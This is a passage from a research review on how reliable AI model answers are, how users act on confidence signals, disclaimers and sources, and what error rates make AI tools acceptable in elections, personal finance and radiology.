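Studies disagree about how often models share errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered multiple-choice questions wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

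The question format probably explains some of this gap, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. Llama3.1-70B is also much larger than Qwen2.5-14B and may have learned more of the answers. But the low figure may rise as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

### Whether sound-looking reasoning vouches for the answer

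Many assistants show their working, which users can also judge. This helps more when the steps and the answer are usually right or wrong together, and when users can spot a false step.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, graded models' answers separately from the arguments for them. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 very hard physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, but 24 of those (about 16%) contained at least one false step. The false step undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24. The others involved abandoned attempts, side remarks, or slips that didn't affect the result.

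All 83 wrong answers had a false step in their working, so in this set sound working always led to a right answer. However, the graders knew the correct answers, which may have made them search harder for faults in the wrong solutions. A user who could recognise sound working could have relied on the answers it led to, but recognising it is difficult. Physicists and a separate panel of AI reviewers agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained a false step.

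Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Their balanced accuracy averaged 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones. At those rates, about a fifth of the solutions it did not flag contained a false step.

Models seem to be less critical of a solution's reasoning when its final answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, introduced flaws such as a missing step or a circular argument into correct solutions to mathematics problems, while keeping the right answers. Recent leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, graded 17% to 48% of these solutions as flawless. The models often solved the problem themselves and accepted the solution because the answers matched. In a test on easier problems, 195 people caught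 the flaws 75% of the time, nearly as often as they solved the problems correctly (81%).

A model's working can also consist of true steps that don't establish the answer. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions without knowing which model wrote them, then used the labels to calibrate an automatic judge. The judge flagged shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking it against a few cases, in 8% to 44% of right answers to hard problems, depending on the model. Shortcuts appeared in about 2% of solutions to easy problems and 37% of solutions to the hardest. The judge missed many of the shortcuts the specialists found, so the true shares are probably higher.

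An answer reached by a shortcut can still be reliable if it can be checked. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size and tried nearby primes until the product matched. This is poor evidence that the model can do the intended number theory, but multiplying the primes proves the answer correct. A formula guessed from a few cases lacks such a proof and may fail on other cases.

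Older models varied widely in how well they could justify their right answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former mathematics olympiad contestants and finalists grade models' proofs. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and OpenAI o3's by almost 30%. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their working can be trusted.

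### When errors become rare

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers. The first two columns of figures apply it to 1,000 answers from a weaker model and 1,000 from a better one:

| | 200 errors | 20 errors | 20 errors, mostly repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 160 | 16 | 10 |
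| Right answers flagged | 80 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 14% | 9% |
| Errors not flagged | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 5.3% | 0.45% | 1.1% |

A user who checks every flagged answer finds an error about two times in three with the weaker model and about one time in seven with the better one. If each check takes three minutes, finding an error takes about four and a half minutes with the weaker model and 21 with the better one. Spending 21 minutes per error may still be worthwhile for drug doses, but perhaps not for trivia.

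Unflagged answers become much less likely to be wrong, mainly because the model itself makes fewer errors. In each of the first two cases, the detector cuts the error rate among unflagged answers to roughly a quarter of what it would be without screening.

This assumes that the detector still catches 80% of errors after the model improves. The last column shows the result if the remaining errors are harder to detect. Suppose the detector catches 95% of varying errors and 20% of repeated ones. If the weaker model makes 160 varying errors and 40 repeated ones, the detector catches 152 and 8, or 80% overall. If the better model makes 8 varying errors and 12 repeated ones, the detector catches only about half. Screening then reduces the share of wrong answers from 2% overall to 1.1% among unflagged answers, which is much less protection than one would expect from the original test.

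Rare errors are also hard to measure, because faults in a benchmark can outnumber them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined 152 answers that the graders of three physics benchmarks had marked wrong. They attributed only four to model errors and the other 148 to faulty questions, answer keys or grading.

Mistakes in the answer key can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a model makes 20 real errors in 1,000 answers, and the key wrongly marks another 20 correct answers as errors. A detector that catches 80% of real errors flags 16 of them, and suppose it also flags 2 of the mislabeled correct answers. Its measured catch rate is then 18 out of 40, or 45%.

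Some people rely on a model's own signals to detect errors, while others insist on an outside check. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure how many repeated errors a detector catches on questions from ordinary use. They would have to ask a current leading model each question several times, vary the wording, and check the answers against outside sources instead of an untested answer key. They could then report what share of the errors repeat and how many of those the detector catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that earlier work had not measured the share of errors that repeat.

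The detector also has to work on subjects it was not trained on. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find errors that two models shared, and its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. If a detector caught most errors on new subjects, users could leave many unflagged answers unchecked. Otherwise, they would have to check any answer where an error would have serious consequences, however certain the model appeared.

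## Whether people act well on signs of unreliability

A detector that flags doubtful answers helps only if people treat those answers differently. People can err by accepting a wrong answer (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance). A warning that reduces overreliance can increase underreliance, so an experiment that counts only how often people accept wrong answers can make a useless warning look effective.

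### Trusting less and trusting better

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user decides whether to accept each one. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The counts are invented:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 | 18% |
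| Same warning on every answer | 54 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 62 | 18% |
| Flag on doubtful answers | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 | 8% |

The general warning makes the user accept a quarter fewer right answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones. Overreliance falls, but the same share of accepted answers is wrong. The user rejects 18 more right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The flag prevents ten accepted errors without those extra rejections of right answers. Researchers call this better-placed trust appropriate reliance.

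### What readers infer from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its readers. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions.

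The models' own probabilities, which participants couldn't see, separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The other 179 participants read replies that varied in length and stated confidence. "I am not sure" lowered their estimates and "I am sure" raised them. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

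To estimate the effect of honest wording, the team selected the cases in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's own probability. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But when participants had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they got no more of them right. Across those experiments, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give a reader a better one, though outside the experiment they could look it up or leave the question open.

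Longer explanations raise people's trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this happens because people read the explanations shallowly and treat length as a sign of quality. This habit is reasonable when the explanation comes from a person, because someone who doesn't know a subject usually struggles to discuss it fluently and in detail. But a language model can write a fluent, detailed case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Training on human ratings may add to the problem, because raters tend to prefer longer and more detailed replies.

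### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered four correctly and four wrongly, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The team got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct.

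| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Even so, participants did little better than a coin toss, partly because the team had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

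Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they saw an explanation.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link rejected the answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, and took about twice as long over each question. The links may not explain all of this difference, since careful people are probably more likely to open them. Some participants judged an answer by whether it had links at all, and 29 said they had rejected answers that had none. That was fairly safe in this study because the links were real and relevant, but it is riskier with commercial assistants, whose citations sometimes don't support the claims beside them.

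Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers that these explanations disproved, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions therefore helped people reject wrong answers, although with only three of them, differences between the questions could account for some of the effect.

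In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared different kinds of explanation. They asked 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge a model's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
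|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

The paper concludes that one-sided explanations and written reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell the difference. The figures support this for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not for full written reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides.

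The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47%, when people saw only the answer, and lowest, at 41%, when they saw arguments for and against it. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the seven-point drop in accepted errors with two-sided explanations could easily be due to chance. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger test.

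### Disclaimers, highlighting and confidence labels

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways to make people more careful with a language model's advice. In the study, 400 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it. Another saw it with the model's less probable words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it, and a control group saw the plain advice.

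The table covers logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| Form of advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers mostly reduced people's trust in both good and bad advice, although the drops for good advice were not statistically significant. The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed (p = 0.04), and no change did so on the bean-counting task. If none of the three changes had any real effect, six independent comparisons would still give at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time, so the disclaimer result needs to be replicated.

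People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had been right to follow or ignore advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions than after correct ones.

A general disclaimer is unlikely to help much, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike and so doesn't show which are wrong. It can help only by making people check answers more carefully, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

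*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the assistants that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public, and reports the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that discrediting AI as a source made people trust it less in general, but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims it had produced.

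More specific warnings seem to work better. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, those people caught more errors and relied on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Such a warning can improve decisions because it applies to only some answers.

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to use it, which many studies treat as one step. All 18 studies in their main table examine the decision, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, doubted the answer but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

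Reliability indicators that vary from answer to answer could in principle work better than a fixed disclaimer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of one chat about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator or with one of five combinations of confidence labels, percentages, source icons and cautious or confident wording.

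The confidence indicators had very small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63. The team assigned the indicators regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment did not test indicators that matched accuracy. If the two effects add up, however, right answers marked high would have scored only about 0.3 points more than wrong answers marked low.

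The team's interviews with eight users suggest one reason. Some thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. If users understand a label this way, it could make them check answers less.

### Giving up after one error

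After the ratings, Warren and colleagues revealed whether each answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. It fell especially far when a wrong answer had been marked as high-confidence.

Psychologists call the tendency to reject an automated system after seeing it make a mistake algorithm aversion. Losing trust is not always irrational, though. Suppose a new user thinks a tool is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or only 60% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is the better tool falls from 50% to

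$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.40} \approx 11\%$$

If the same error follows ten answers that the user knows were right, the chance is still about 93%. Participants who saw a single exchange had good reason to lose a lot of trust, but someone who has checked months of good answers and gives up after one error is probably making a mistake. Even a tool that is right 95% of the time has about a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 uses.

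In ordinary life, many people keep trusting language models despite hallucinations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about using ChatGPT. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some people learned about hallucinations from the survey. One of them, who had often used ChatGPT to summarise texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Others adjusted their trust to the task. One trusted the answers fully when an error wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answers had to be correct.

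These answers don't show who was rejecting good output, because the survey didn't measure how reliable ChatGPT was for each person. Experiments can measure this, but their results vary. Bo and colleagues' control group ignored 34% of the good advice on the logic questions. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with the real ChatGPT and could ask as many follow-ups as they liked. They accepted 33 of the 34 answers that were initially right and 9 of the 13 that were initially wrong, so overreliance was a much bigger problem than rejecting good answers.

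### How far the experiments resemble ordinary use

Some features of these experiments probably make people seem worse at acting on signs of unreliability than they are. The questions were unusually hard, and in several studies participants had agreed not to search for answers elsewhere. Participants also had little at stake. Bo and colleagues, for example, offered a bonus of at most 26 cents. People may check more carefully when the stakes are higher, such as when choosing a medicine.

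Other features of the experiments probably make people look better than they would in ordinary use. Participants knew that some answers might be wrong, and in several experiments their main task was to judge them. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people using an assistant are usually trying to get something done, and that people rarely question whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth. Bo and colleagues also made participants think about each question before they saw any advice, which many ordinary users don't do.

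The effect of a general warning also depends on the share of wrong answers. Several of the experiments made half of the answers wrong, which makes general distrust seem to do little harm. In the invented example with 80 right answers, the general warning cut good decisions from 76 to 62. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and the same acceptance rates, it would cut them only from 55 to about 54. A warning that seems harmless in the laboratory could therefore do more damage when people use a more accurate assistant.

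In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. In Kim and colleagues' study, 61% of participants never opened a link. The two results are hard to compare because people may check more when they care about the question, but the gap is a reason not to treat survey answers as a measure of how much people check.

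In the review by Blanchard and colleagues, the largest test of people working with real models is a randomised study by Bean and colleagues. It gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The three models they used named relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual resources. The models are now old and the patients were imaginary, but the result shows that people using a model can do much worse than the model does alone. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from people accepting the models' errors, since they can also leave out symptoms or overlook correct advice.

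### Whether to rely on the user's vigilance

One side of the dispute favors teaching people about these systems and equipping them to judge the answers. All assistants make errors, and the user usually knows best what an answer is for and how much harm a mistake would do. Withholding every doubtful answer would also remove many useful ones. Ryser and colleagues recommend that people learn how language models work, check answers as carefully as the situation requires, and treat the model as an assistant.

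The best evidence that people can act well on signs of unreliability is that sources improved their decisions and that wording matched to the model's confidence improved their estimates. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions of where a system fails also worked, and they are the closest thing here to teaching. There is less evidence that general lessons help. When Kim and colleagues showed people useful follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, only 3 of 47 final answers changed, all from wrong to right.

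The other side holds that a design is unsafe if it depends on users being constantly vigilant. People get tired and hurry, and a mostly accurate assistant gives them little reason to keep checking. This side can cite Kim and colleagues' study, in which most participants never opened a link in a session of about 15 minutes. A professional duty to verify citations doesn't solve the problem, because some lawyers still file invented ones.

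Blanchard and colleagues add that an organisation may display a disclaimer while advertising the same tool as reliable. They also cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

Judging by the sizes of the effects, changing the system, where possible, is better than relying on people to spot wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to bare answers cut acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%, a reduction of about an eighth. If people's behaviour stays the same, a developer who removes a quarter of the wrong answers before anyone sees them would prevent about twice as many accepted errors. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check removed more than a quarter of wrong answers, but it also removed some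 right ones.

Better systems will still let some errors through, so user checks remain useful. Designers can make checking easier, for example by showing the relevant source passage beside each claim, as some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted. Such checks may be enough for a question about a house plant. But one accepted error in a drug dose could injure someone, and none of these experiments gives an organisation good reason to rely on the user to catch it.

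## What failure rate makes a tool unsafe

Whether an error rate is safe depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it. People judge this by four main standards: a fixed limit on errors for each use, a comparison with whatever the tool replaces, the rate of errors that nobody catches, and responsibility for each harmful statement regardless of the average error rate. The size of the harm matters to all four, so this section begins with a rule for weighing a possible harm against the burden of preventing it.

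### When a check pays for itself

Checking an answer is worth the cost when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the loss if someone acts on the error, and $c$ is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs 5 euros and acting on a wrong answer costs 1,000 euros. The break-even probability is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If 2% of answers are wrong, each unchecked answer carries an expected loss of 20 euros, so the check saves 15 euros on average. If 0.2% are wrong, the expected loss is 2 euros, and the check costs more than it saves.

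This assumes that nobody would notice the error later. If other people catch a share $s$ of the errors before they do harm, the rule becomes

$$p\,(1-s)\,L > c$$

If 80% of errors are caught later, the break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Late corrections usually cost money too, and at 100 euros each they lower the break-even probability to about 1.8%.

Whether a user should check an answer depends on the probability that this particular answer is wrong, not on the tool's average error rate. In the earlier example of a detector applied to a model with 2% errors, 0.45% of the unflagged answers were wrong. That is just under the break-even rate of 0.5%, so a user could accept them unchecked. But when most of the model's errors were repeated ones, which the detector tended to miss, 1.1% of the unflagged answers were wrong, so the user should check the unflagged answers too.

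The table applies an error rate of 2% to three uses, with invented costs:

| Use | Loss from an error | Cost of a check | Break-even error rate | Worth checking at 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an internal email | €20 | €1 | 5% | No |
| Stating a price in a contract | €1,000 | €5 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Working out a drug dose | €100,000 | €5 | 0.005% | Yes |

A tool with this error rate is fine for drafting the email, where the expected loss is 40 cents. Checking the dose is clearly worthwhile, but it may not make the tool acceptable for that task. If the check catches 90% of wrong doses, two patients in 1,000 still receive a wrong dose, and the expected loss is 200 euros per dose. Saving 5 euros' worth of a nurse's time doesn't justify that loss, unless the nurse's own calculations would cause about as much harm after the same check.

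Any value placed on an injury is contentious, and the rule adds up gains and losses that affect different people. If Smethurst had dialled the wrong number, he would have lost a minute, and Gray would have received a call from a stranger. Users who consider only their own losses will check answers too little.

### Fixed limits graded by severity

Safety engineers have long set numerical limits that get stricter as the possible harm grows. American and European aviation regulators advise that a failure that would destroy an airliner should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. For failures that add significantly to the crew's workload, the limit is about one in 100,000. The international standard IEC 61508 has four levels for electronic safety functions such as emergency shutdowns. A function that is rarely needed may fail between one time in 10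 and one time in 100 when it is needed at the lowest level, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 at the highest.

An August 2026 proposal applies the same approach to language models. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives each use a "failure budget", the largest number of failures it may have per 1,000 requests:

| Class | Examples | Limit per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage, legal filings | 1 |
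| Customer-facing | Customer service, product recommendations | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Internal search, document summaries | 20 |
| Experimental | Prototypes, research assistants | 100 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The share of the budget that a tool has used is then

$$\frac{\text{weighted failures}}{\text{requests}/1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{\text{limit}}$$

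Suppose a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high-severity failure. The weighted total is 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the limit. (The paper works the same example and prints 50%, apparently by mistake.)

The best argument for fixed limits is that they are set before anyone chooses a model. Bajaj wants the business and its lawyers to assign the class at that stage, so that they don't accept more risk because of an impressive benchmark score. A fixed limit also gives an outside auditor a definite standard to test against, although showing that a tool stays under one failure in 1,000 takes a lot of testing.

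The numbers have little support. Bajaj calls the strictest limit consistent with the Basel rules for banks, but cites an EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. The weights are also too close together. Six trivial slips by a triage tool use as much of the budget as one failure that could kill a patient, whereas the losses in the table of three uses differ by a factor of 5,000. Because the limit is a rate, the number of permitted failures also grows with use. A triage service with a million requests a year could have 333 critical failures and stay within its budget.

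### Measured rates for elections, money and radiology

Recent studies of high-stakes subjects have found failure rates far above these limits, but the rates depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a failure.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six assistants for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies threats to democracy. In June 2026 they collected 2,400 answers about elections in ten American states, half in English and half in Spanish. For each state, 15 questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, about matters such as registration and postal voting, and five contained false or misleading claims. The team first compiled complete answers to the voter questions from official sources. A language model then looked for possible faults in the assistants' answers, and seven analysts made the final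 classification.

Of the 900 English answers to voter questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, and Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. Across all the assistants, 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete. The assistants did much better on English questions that contained a false claim, and none affirmed the claim more than 4% of the time.

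According to the report, the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of those in English, could have misled people in a way that affected their ability to vote. The report classes an answer as incomplete if its core is correct but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. If those answers count too, 29% of the English answers could have kept someone from voting or having their vote counted.

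The team chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the questions were probably harder than average. It asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have.

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) defined success even more strictly. Saturn is a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms, so it has an interest in showing that general chatbots fall short. It tested 18 models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. According to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Saturn ran each question five times and passed an answer only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

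The 17 current models failed 57% of the time on average. The failure rate was 46% on the easiest questions and 88% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39% of the time.

At least 55% of the failures were incomplete answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated guidance made up 2.3% of the failures. Even a small share of failures can be expensive. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), which relays the Financial Times's account of the study, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly explained a pension rule in a way that could have led to a £17,500 tax bill. Another answer included an invented rule that people who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans.

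*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates harmful errors from harmless ones most carefully. The team gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, each under six conditions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them, and the team called choosing one of these a high-risk error. They also counted how often a model made a dangerous error with high confidence, meaning it mostly chose the same option when asked repeatedly.

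| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous errors made with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Documents from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| An explanation by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

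In the sixth condition, filling the model's input with as much retrieved text as would fit raised accuracy by only half a point compared with giving it the question alone.

A more accurate search method can still lead to more high-risk errors. Out of 1,000 answers, the multi-step search led to fewer wrong ones than the single search (219 versus 240), but more of them were high-risk (103 versus 96). The high-risk difference is only about one and a half questions per model and might not hold for another set of questions. Across the whole table, accuracy and safety mostly improved together. The clinician's explanation improved both by far the most, but nobody can write one without already knowing the answer, so it only shows what ideal documents could achieve.

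High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error when they saw the question alone. Those 15 questions were 7.5% of the test but accounted for at least a third of all high-risk errors. If a hospital could recognise such questions in advance, it could block them and remove much of the danger without much effect on the tool's average accuracy.

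The next table shows how much each failure rate depends on the definition of failure. It adds a study by the evaluation company Forum AI, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Answers | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Voter questions in English | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% outdated or inaccurate |
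| Forum AI's election questions | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% contained a factual error |
| Saturn's financial questions | 57% missed at least one requirement | 3.5% invented a rule |
| Radiology questions without documents | 26.5% wrong | 12% high-risk |

Changing the definition wouldn't bring these tools within Bajaj's limits. About 107 in 1,000 of GPT-5.5's English answers to voters were inaccurate or incomplete. Even if all of them counted as low-severity failures, the weighted total would be about 54, and the limit for a customer-facing tool is 5. The radiology models made 26 high-risk errors per 1,000 answers even with the clinician's explanation, and the limit for medical triage is 1. These tests used demanding questions, so the rates in ordinary use may be lower, but they would have to be many times lower to meet the limits.

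### Comparison with what the tool replaces

A strict limit on a tool's error rate can keep a worse alternative in use. Suppose people who do a job by hand make 50 serious errors per 1,000 cases and a tool makes 30. A limit of 10 would rule out the tool, leaving 20 more serious errors per 1,000 cases than if it were used. On this view, a tool is unsafe only if it does more harm than what people would use instead.

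The answer then depends on what people would use instead. A voter who doesn't ask a chatbot can look at the state's election website. de la Fuente and colleagues took the correct answers for their test mainly from such official sites, so a chatbot could at best match the sites' accuracy, though it might be easier to understand. Most of the assistants they tested would be a poor substitute for these sites for anyone able to find the right page.

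For money questions, the alternative to AI advice is often no advice. According to 金融界, only about 9% of British adults receive regulated financial advice. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI advice would move people closer to the saving, spending and investing patterns that standard economic models recommend. However, Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* notes that the advice often failed to adjust properly when someone lost a job.

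Choukhmane's finding is compatible with Saturn's failure rate of 57%. Saturn compared each answer with a complete and correct one, while Choukhmane's finding is about whether people would move in the right direction. An answer that tells someone to save more but omits a deadline fails Saturn's test, yet may still move that person in the right direction. A human adviser who forgot the deadline would also fail Saturn's test, so we can't conclude from the 57% that chatbots are worse than advisers unless advisers answer the same questions and are marked the same way.

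Human error rates are available for some professions, but rarely for the same task. Reviews of radiology commonly put errors at about 3% to 5% of everyday reports. That rate is hard to compare with the models' 12% rate of high-risk errors without documents, because radiologists interpret images, many of them normal, while the models chose between options on a written test. The 12% also counts only high-risk errors, whereas many errors in radiologists' reports do no harm.

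A fair comparison must include the people who use the tool. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, the models did well alone, but the people using them did no better than the control group. A tool that beats a doctor on a test may therefore not help patients.

An average error rate also doesn't show how many people receive the same wrong answer. A clerk who has misunderstood a registration deadline misleads the voters at one counter, but an assistant that gets the deadline wrong can mislead everyone who asks about it, even if its overall error rate is lower than the clerk's. The same error reaching thousands of voters in one week could affect an election, while thousands of unrelated errors probably would not.

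### Errors that nobody catches

An error that someone notices in time costs only the correction, so some people judge a tool by the errors that get past every check. If a tool is wrong with probability $e$ and people or software catch a share $d$ of the errors, the rate that matters is

$$e\,(1-d)$$

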